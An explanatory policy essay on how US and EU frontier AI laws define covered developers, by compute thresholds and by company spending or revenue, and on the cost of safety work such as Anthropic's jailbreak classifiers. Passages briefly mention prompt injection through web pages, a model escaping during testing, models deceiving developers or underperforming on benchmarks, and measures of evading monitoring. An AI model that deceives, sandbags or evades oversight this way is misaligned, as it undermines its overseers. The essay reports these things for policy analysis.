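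Kaplan's post contains some evidence of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than its o3 at predicting text but scored 137 on the index, against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure prediction on different data and the index scores came from different test set-ups. They also don't show how much compute the reinforcement learning used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a separate index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning, which fits the same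 explanation but doesn't prove it.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a question, and it doesn't count as training compute. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model reasoned at length before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Letting a model reason for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses about 100 times as much compute on that question but doesn't change the model's legal status.

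In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 1 trillion parameters took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The developer then trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion that the teacher wrote. By the rule of thumb, this takes 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The student won't match the teacher at everything, but it may do the dangerous task equally well.

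The law could also count the compute used to generate the teacher's text, which is synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher's trillion tokens took another 2 × 10^24 operations. That brings the student's total to 5 × 10^24, still only a twentieth of the American threshold. To cover the student, a law would have to count the teacher's own training or have a separate rule for distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, later amended, had such a rule, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

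### What counts as training

The statutes need a single number for each model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several reasons why developers and regulators could disagree about it.

Training runs often fail partway, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. Suppose a run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations fails at 60% and restarts from the last good copy, saved at 40%. The developer repeats a fifth of the work and uses 1.08 × 10^26 operations in total, though the finished model is no better than planned. If the repeated work counts towards the compute threshold, the model is a frontier model. The same question arises for compute used on an experimental technique that adds nothing to the model's abilities.

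The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces SB 53's rule for counting training compute, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The rule doesn't mention failed runs or synthetic data. The FRONTIER Act's wording is very similar. A recital of the EU AI Act, however, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Two jurisdictions could therefore reach different totals for the same model, even if they used the same threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states with laws that look identical could also reach different totals.

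Under SB 53, a start-up doesn't become a frontier developer by downloading a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and making small adjustments to it. The adjusted model's total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, but the definition also requires that the person has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. The federal definition is less explicit on this point.

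Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise two harder questions. First, future models might keep learning after release, and if the law counted all the compute they used in service, any popular model would eventually be classed as a frontier model. Second, a company might use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold. The new model might be more dangerous than the old one. The law could cover it because of where the design came from, but someone would then have to decide how much of the design came from the old model and how much from the engineers.

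A regulator could answer most of these questions with a detailed accounting rule, as tax authorities do, but companies would then have a reason to arrange their training around the rule. A developer that expects to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations can cut its training data by 6% and avoid coverage, with almost no loss of capability. Regulators would have to audit training records to catch such cases, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would use up money and staff without making anyone safer. They are probably right about models just below the line. Records of a company's largest runs would still be useful, since they also show what the company is building.

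### Who can change the number

Since any figure goes out of date, the laws provide ways to revise it.

| Law or bill | Line | Can a model above it get out? | Can a model below it be covered? | Who can move the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, if the developer rebuts the presumption | Yes, if the Commission designates it | The Commission, in either direction |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | No | No | The legislature, with yearly advice |
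| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | No | No | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes. Anthropic's disclosure came less than a month before the first deadline.

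The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, aiming to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't. The review would have to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency.

These instructions conflict. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute. If the first review found that models trained with 3 × 10^24 operations had the capabilities that worried Congress when it passed the law, the Under Secretary could decline to raise the threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

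The limit protects small companies from a regulator that might keep extending its reach. But the bill already reserves its safety framework and audit duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so a lower compute threshold would not impose those duties on a start-up. Letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold, perhaps with a chance for Congress to object to a reduction, would fit the bill's purpose better.

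### Using capability tests as the trigger

Lawmakers could stop using training compute as a proxy and regulate models that can do dangerous things. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would be covered even if distillation or better algorithms had let its developer train it with very little compute.

The difficulty is the same one that the hypothetical companies A and B faced when they had to withhold any model they found to be dangerous. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of having the ability, and finding it leads to a delay that costs $100 million. Company A spends $5 million on thorough tests that find the ability 90% of the time when it is there, so its expected cost is $5 million plus 27% of $100 million, or $32 million. Company B spends $500,000 on light tests that find it 20% of the time, so its expected cost is $500,000 plus 6% of $100 million, or $6.5 million.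 In this example, the rule costs the careful company about five times as much as the careless one.

A compute trigger doesn't reward a company for testing less, because testing less doesn't change how much compute the company has used. Under a capability trigger, the incentive to test less would weaken if government staff or an independent verifier ran the tests. But the law would still have to specify which models they should test, and it can't base that choice on the results of tests that nobody has run yet.

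Capabilities are also hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark can be a large improvement or a trivial one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe a related problem with skills that could speed up AI research. They conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow. A legal threshold can do without a perfect scale, because a test for one dangerous task can have a pass mark. But the test must still work on next year's models, and companies must be able to tell beforehand what counts as a pass.

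Ball and Ramakrishnan object to the timing of capability triggers as well. They think much of the value of frontier regulation lies in helping the public and the government understand dangers before they are obvious. A law that applied only once a model had proved dangerous would start too late for that. The danger may also appear during training, when it is hardest to assess.

Kaplan's own proposal combines measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal for voluntary limits based on how well models predict text, not drafting a legal definition. His list would give an inspector good questions to ask, but a company could not use it to tell in advance whether a law applied.

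### Comparing models with the current best

A law could also define the frontier relative to other models, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This would prevent the number of covered models from growing without limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that such a rule would capture about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while between 45 and 148 models in total would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

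Under a relative compute rule, a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, which companies usually keep secret. A model's coverage could also change without its developer doing anything. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far, and that run used 5 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival then completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the first model is no longer covered, though it is no less dangerous. A relative rule would also miss efficient models, as a fixed one does.

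Comparing capabilities instead of compute would solve that last problem but bring back the measurement problem. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 on its capability index in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law covered every model within five points of the leader, the uncertainty in the leader's score alone would be wider than that margin. A developer could also make its model do badly on the benchmarks that determined whether the law covered it.

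### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. On this view, a threshold can be crude because later tests will correct its errors.

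A filter that wrongly includes some harmless models can still work well if the next step is cheap. Suppose 100 models exceed the line and only ten are dangerous. If each model must first undergo a $50,000 screening test, the developers of the 90 harmless models pay $4.5 million in total. If each must undergo a $2 million audit instead, they pay $180 million, and the complaints from start-ups become much more serious.

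A compute filter doesn't work for models it wrongly leaves out, because nobody tests them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the line. The American laws have no such provision. Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 showed that this matters, because a threshold of 10^26 can miss the frontier models it is meant to catch. Until then, the laws' supporters could say that the gap hardly mattered because any frontier model would exceed the threshold anyway.

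American lawmakers could fix much of this while keeping a compute threshold. They could lower the threshold, require only a short screening test from developers just above it, and let a regulator designate dangerous models below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and have the law select large AI companies by their spending, so a company's duties would no longer depend on the compute used for each model.

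## Drawing the line by company: spending and revenue

In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed making a characteristic of the company, such as its research spending, the main trigger for frontier regulation. Once a company met the trigger, the law would cover its risky activities as a whole, including those that have little to do with any particular model.

### Why some dangers belong to the company

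Poor security or careless hiring at a frontier developer can be as dangerous as a bad model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a foreign government stealing a company's new training method that makes models far more capable. The government could then build dangerous models of its own without taking a model from the company. Their other examples include sabotage by a badly vetted employee and the secret abolition of an internal safety check. A rule about how developers handle their models would not cover any of these.

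Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a company owns a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but if an employee connects them, the agent can act on that information. A regulator that examined the two models separately might approve both.

A company rule also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, merge them and attach new tools. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to decide which changes are substantial. The federal bill leaves that to a Commerce Department official, who would have 180 days to write the criteria. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability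 or dangerous tendency it had found in its systems. Between reports, it would also disclose major decisions, regardless of what it called the resulting model.

American law already regulates much of finance by company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bank with at least $250 billion in assets faces extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Drug rules, by contrast, apply mainly to individual drugs. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to where the danger comes from. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, but usually nothing a drug company does after shipping a pill will make that pill more dangerous. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its developer must keep defending it against new attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web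 page to trick an AI agent into revealing its user's data.

The contrast is slightly overstated, since drug regulators also inspect factories. It also fits models that developers keep on their own servers better. A model whose weights anyone can download is closer to the pill, because its developer can no longer change or recall it.

The proposal should also need less upkeep. New models appear every few months, but the list of companies that can build the best ones changes slowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods, so they should have to revise a spending trigger less often. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations strengthens this argument, because a spending trigger works no matter how little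 compute each model uses.

### The $1 billion sample trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human thinking. A bank that spent more than $1 billion on fraud detection software would therefore not be covered.

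Counting planned spending brings new companies under the law early. If a start-up raises $3 billion and budgets $1.5 billion for its first year, the law covers it before it has trained anything.

The wording is only an illustration. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine two tests and require a company to meet either one or both. They could also regulate a whole company because of one model it had trained. For example, a law could apply to any developer that had trained a model with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute, and then cover its staff vetting, security and smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the defects of compute triggers.

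### Revenue and spending tests in the laws

American lawmakers have combined the two approaches differently, using company size mainly to decide which frontier developers get the heavier duties. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that meets the 10^26 compute test counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

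The revenue test was a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis.

An early discussion draft of the federal legislation used the same $500 million figure, as ArcaMax reported. The FRONTIER Act added spending. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that meets the same compute test is:

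- a **large** frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a **very large** frontier developer if, over the same period, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The company has to include its affiliates in the calculation and repeat it on the first day of every month. Only very large developers need a licensed independent verifier.

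### Four companies under three rules

The following invented companies show how much depends on the choice of trigger.

- **The laboratory** has investors but no customers. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research, has no revenue, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- **The software firm** earns $600 million a year, mostly from older products. It has spent $800 million on AI development over three years and has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
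- **The giant** earns $60 billion a year, spends $20 billion a year on AI and has trained several models above 10^26 operations.
- **The distiller** earns $20 million a year and spends $15 million. It trained a small model on the outputs of one of the giant's models, using 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Company | Model above 10^26? | Sample $1 billion trigger | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
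| Laboratory | Yes | Covered | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Software firm | Yes | Not covered | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, not large |
| Giant | Yes | Covered | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Distiller | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

All three rules cover the giant and miss the distiller, but they differ on the companies in between. California places heavier duties on the software firm than on the laboratory, although the laboratory spends about seven and a half times as much on AI each year. If the purpose is to watch the companies most likely to produce new and dangerous capabilities, the laboratory should have the heavier duties.

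Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the giant if it kept every model below 10^26 operations, but the sample trigger would.

### How a revenue test exempts a rich laboratory

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI is outside the large tier, whatever it earns. The Act's $50 million revenue test therefore matters only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion and earned $50 million or less over three years. These are well-funded laboratories with few or no customers. The test does not protect ordinary start-ups, so Congress could delete it without adding duties for small firms.

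The exemption leaves a gap in what the government knows. California requires transparency reports only when a developer releases a model, so the laboratory in the example, which uses its models only internally, never has to publish one. Nor does it have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, because only large developers must do that and it does not count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but those reports come only after something has gone wrong.

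The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, even one that sold nothing, to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the duty to report on internal risks applies only to the large and very large tiers, so the Secretary might have no warning that an order was needed.

The exemption would make sense if misuse by customers were the only danger. A model that nobody outside the company can use cannot help a stranger make a weapon, and revenue is a rough guide to how many people a developer's products affect. But these reasons do not apply to theft, sabotage or a model that escapes during testing, as in the Hugging Face case.

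A revenue test can also take effect late. Suppose the laboratory launches a product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion that year. California uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the laboratory would not become a large developer until January 2028. The federal test would apply much sooner. Even if the laboratory earned $10 million a month, it would pass $50 million during June and enter the large tier on 1 July. In California it would never become large at that rate, because it would earn only $120 million a year.

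### What counts as spending

A spending trigger avoids these problems, but lawmakers have to define spending. The FRONTIER Act counts costs that a company has paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts. Companies normally spread the cost of chips over several years, but under the Act, if a developer buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses them only for training, the whole amount counts at once.

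Spending is harder to attribute when a developer uses the same chips for training and for answering customers' questions. If training takes 60% of the chips' time, a regulator might attribute $900 million to AI development, which is below the threshold. At 70%, the figure is $1.05 billion, which is above it. The developer controls the records used to calculate this share, and the share changes from week to week.

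Cloud companies can supply a laboratory with computing time in return for shares instead of cash. A laboratory that received $800 million of computing this way could argue that it had paid nothing, while a regulator could argue that it had incurred a cost. The Commerce Department would need a rule on whether such deals count as spending before the first case arose.

The federal definition also counts spending on safety. Suppose two developers each spend $960 million on training over three years. One spends another $60 million on security and evaluation, and its rival spends $10 million. Only the careful developer reaches $1 billion, so it must pay for an annual audit that its rival avoids. Congress could exclude security and evaluation from the total, but developers would then have a reason to label training costs as evaluation. Since the problem affects only companies close to the line,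 counting everything is probably the better choice.

The revenue and spending thresholds can also become outdated. As with the compute threshold, the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, so a company that developed frontier models on $700 million over three years would stay outside the large tier unless Congress acted.

### Affiliates, joint ventures and contractors

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several companies. The usual defence is to add up the spending or revenue of all companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already do this in banking, labour law and bankruptcy. They also argue that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would be obvious.

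The defence depends on how "affiliate" is defined. The California Legislature defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out the simplest case, a parent that owns a subsidiary directly. If the parent spent $700 million on AI over three years and the subsidiary spent $600 million, they would pass $1 billion together but not separately. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result, and Congress could prevent the argument by copying California's wording.

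Joint ventures are a more serious problem, because neither text defines control. Suppose two companies, each with $2 billion in annual revenue, own equal halves of a venture that trains a frontier model and sells nothing. If either parent controls the venture, California adds that parent's revenue to the venture's, which makes the venture a large developer. If neither does, the heavier duties don't apply. Lawmakers could treat anyone with a quarter of the shares as an affiliate, but this might also cover investors who have no say in how the company trains its models.

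The federal bill would require large, privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more. This would help officials spot such arrangements, but a venture that had avoided being classed as large would not have to name its owners.

A developer probably can't avoid a spending trigger by hiring contractors, since their fees count as spending. But contractors can be left without whistleblower protection. The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September that legislators had removed the protection for contractors. If a developer pays an outside firm to test its models, the law's whistleblower rules may not protect the people who know most about the results.

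### Staying just under the line

Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below. Toner and Fist, who held workshops on how to define frontier AI, cite the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. Many people and businesses have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones, even though the rule only requires a report. A research team or a training run is much harder to split than a payment, because splitting it can ruin the work.

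The incentive therefore depends on how far a company is from the line. A developer that had spent $1.02 billion over three years could leave the FRONTIER Act's large tier by cutting $21 million, about 2% of its budget. If complying cost $10 million a year, it might well drop its least promising projects. A company that needs $5 billion to build a competitive model cannot leave the tier without giving up that model. Avoidance is less worrying because the companies most able to do it are the furthest from the frontier.

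The very large tier is easier to stay out of, because a company has to remain below only one of its two thresholds. A developer that had spent $30 billion would fall outside it as long as its revenue over three years did not exceed $5 billion. A fast-growing laboratory could be in that position without planning it. Covering companies that exceed either threshold would close this gap, but it would also bring in some firms with high revenue and modest AI spending.

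Some companies may not disclose that a law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from an earlier AI law in New York that letting companies decide for themselves whether they are covered can lead to widespread "null compliance" and may prevent the law from having its intended effect. Officials can easily check revenue and spending at a company that publishes detailed accounts, but private laboratories publish little. If every frontier developer, whatever its size, filed a short annual declaration of revenue and AI spending, officials would know which companies were approaching a threshold, and filing would cost the companies almost nothing.

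### When a small developer is dangerous

The most serious objection to company triggers is that a dangerous developer may be small. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues also advise against general measures of company size. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic might look small by number of employees. Tests based on size could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

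A trigger based on AI spending largely avoids catching big companies in other industries, because a supermarket's grocery sales don't count towards it. It also covers a laboratory with few employees but an enormous budget. It still misses a developer that spends little because it distils its model from another company's.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The July 2025 version of the bill would have gone further by requiring the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature, with a plan, on concluding that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to those developers directly.

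Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most advanced developers would still need their own rules even if dangerous capabilities spread widely. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers during training, may appear first in the most capable systems. Others, such as help with biological weapons, may be worse when the model can also carry out long tasks by itself. On this view, a company rule is necessary but may not be enough.

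The case for a company rule is strongest when smaller developers lag behind the frontier. At the rate of efficiency gains that Ho and colleagues estimated, many smaller developers could afford one of today's frontier capabilities within two years, and a company rule would not cover most of them. But the government could learn about the capability two years earlier through the rule, which would help only if someone used that time to prepare.

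Distillation can shorten the delay to months. A company rule can still help a little, because the distiller needs access to the giant's model. A regulator could require the giant to watch for customers who collect its model's answers in bulk, and to cut them off. This would not work if the giant had published the weights. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also extend to later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs. But the orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so they probably would not stop an unrelated distiller.

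Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms had a dangerous capability, a separate company rule with a lower threshold might work. If thousands had it, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use powerful models. Such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening power grids and other critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using frontier models for defence.

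## What safety work costs a developer in competition

Two developers above the same threshold can treat safety very differently, and the more careful one may be at a competitive disadvantage. A developer's safety cost is the money, computing power, delay or lost usefulness it accepts to reduce risk. Safety costs affect competition only when they differ between rivals. If five companies each spend $100 million on testing, none loses ground to the others.

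### Staff and computing power

A safety classifier is a separate AI program that reads conversations with a model and blocks dangerous ones, such as those seeking help with chemical weapons. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its "constitutional" classifiers, named for the written set of rules used to generate their training examples.

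The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer users, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A company that spends $1 billion a year on answering users would pay another $237 million. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) concede in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this overhead, together with unnecessary refusals, made the system less practical to deploy.

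They then redesigned the system, first replacing the classifier that read only the user's prompts with one that read the prompts and the model's answers together. This caught more attacks but raised the cost by half. Next they put a small classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one, and the cost fell by a factor of 5.4. Finally they added a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The finished system costs less than a fortieth as much as the combined classifier did. Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1%, or $10 million for the company in the example.

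The staff cost is harder to estimate, but even a generous guess is small. The paper has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for six months, at $1 million a year each, the project would have cost $14.5 million in salaries. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

These are a developer's own figures for one safeguard, and other safety work may not get cheaper so quickly. But they show that a cost measured in one year can be badly out of date the next, which makes it hard to justify a permanent law by the size of the handicap.

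### Refusals and unwelcome monitoring

A developer is also at a disadvantage when its filter blocks a harmless request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 real conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be a good deal higher or lower. The successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic. At these rates, extra refusals across 10 million conversations would drop from 38,000 to 5,000.

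An average refusal rate like this does not measure how many customers leave, because refusals can be concentrated among a few users. Most people never ask about dangerous viruses, but a vaccine researcher may do so every day, and a few refusals could drive her to a rival.

Monitoring can drive customers away even when it blocks nothing. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for misuse. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" arrangements, under which the company had not kept their data. Banks and hospitals often have strong reasons to want such arrangements.

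Mowshowitz gives the retention rule as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter. He also cites customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly seasonal effects. Because these factors overlapped, the growth figure alone doesn't show how much revenue the rule cost Anthropic.

Anthropic's strict data retention rule for its Fable 5 and 5.1 models lasted twelve weeks for eligible customers. On 1 September, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a replacement that stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero data retention. In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that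 enterprise customers could now keep the records on their own servers. Anthropic had described retention as part of its safety work, and it gave some of that up before the substitute was ready.

### Delay before release

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public in June. The gap of about two months is one of the better documented delays from safety work, but it is an imprecise measure because Fable 5 was a different model and selected users had Mythos in the meantime.

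The US Commerce Department then ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. An imposed delay is not a safety cost in the sense used here, because the developer did not choose it. It can also affect a company that has already spent two months adding safeguards.

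Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a longer wait could cost. Its quarterly revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion in the previous quarter. If a 90-day delay had postponed all of that growth, the company would have lost $5.2 billion in sales. That estimate is surely too high, because customers were also buying more of the older models. But even a tenth of it, $520 million, is more than twice the yearly cost of the first classifiers in the earlier example.

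A developer also keeps paying its bills while a finished model waits for release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards ask their finance chief to work through a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including the computing contracts, obligations to customers and effects on pay. He is right that a company with no money for a pause has more or less decided not to pause. Anthropic could afford the delay. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, against computing commitments of roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would worry more about losing customers to competitors during those three months.

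### Security that slows research

A developer can protect its weights and training methods by letting fewer people see them, keeping important computers off the internet and requiring two people to approve sensitive changes. Each of these measures slows some employees down. If a company's 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes of an eight-hour day to security checks, it loses 250 hours of work a day, equivalent to the work of about 31 researchers, or 3% of its research staff.

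The larger loss may come from ideas not reaching other teams. A team that cannot see what another has learned may spend a month repeating a failed experiment, and the cause will not appear in any timesheet. Developers also have a good excuse for keeping the details private, since attackers would read them too.

### Business declined

In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company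 has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract, and the indirect cost may be larger. The company warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that it also warned investors of possible "political backlash" over its position on safety.

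A frontier law like those now in force would not have removed this handicap. The state laws deal with catastrophic risk and leave developers free to accept or refuse military work. Even under equal testing requirements, the government could still buy from another company willing to supply what Anthropic will not.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Much of what developers call safety work also improves the product. A business that lets an AI agent edit its software wants the agent to follow instructions, leave unrelated files alone and report when a task has failed. Training that produces this behaviour reduces the risk of accidents and makes the agent easier to sell. The redesigned classifiers also improve both safety and the product, because they resist more attacks than the first version and refuse fewer honest users.

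Large customers will also help develop safeguards that suit them. Anthropic developed its replacement for the retention rule with more than 100 of them, in industries such as finance, healthcare and law. Anthropic noted that some misuse involves criminals using stolen customer credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Banks have an interest in catching those criminals, but they didn't want Anthropic to hold their data for a month to do so.

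The commercial record suggests that caution need not ruin a developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic, which has built its public image on safety, had overtaken OpenAI in valuation. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But customers may have chosen Claude because it was good at programming, and cared very little about the company's safety policies. Testing whether a reputation for safety affects sales would require comparing equally capable, similarly priced models from developers with different safety reputations.

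### Which measures need a rule

A safeguard has a private return if it raises the developer's revenue or cuts its costs. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million. If it earns the developer $30 million in extra sales, a sensible company will buy it without a rule. If it earns $5 million but prevents $100 million of expected harm to other people, the company has a commercial reason to skip it, and a rule could help. If it earns $5 million and prevents only $7 million of expected harm, nobody should require it.

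| Measure | Return to the developer | Main benefit to others | Would a profit-seeking company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent to stay within its instructions | A more reliable product | Fewer accidents outside the company | Usually |
| Monitoring for stolen customer credentials | Keeps business customers | Fewer attacks using the model | Often |
| Protecting model weights | Keeps rivals from copying the product | Keeps a dangerous model from criminals | Up to the commercial value of the weights |
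| Blocking help with weapons | Protects its reputation, reduces lawsuits | Fewer deaths in an attack | Probably, while it stays cheap |
| Holding back a model while others repair software flaws | Very little | Safer software for everyone | Rarely |

The last row is close to the Mythos case. The Future of Life Institute notes that the model could also write working attacks on the flaws it found, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Holding the model back gives software makers time to repair the flaws before criminals have a similar tool. This benefits everyone who uses a computer, including Anthropic's competitors, but Anthropic cannot charge them for it.

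A company loses something in a catastrophe, so it gains something by preventing one. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour by the models it uses internally could undermine its safety research. But Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would leave the public to bear much of the loss.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, but the imbalance still illustrates how a company can leave out harms to the public while having to account for harms to its investors.

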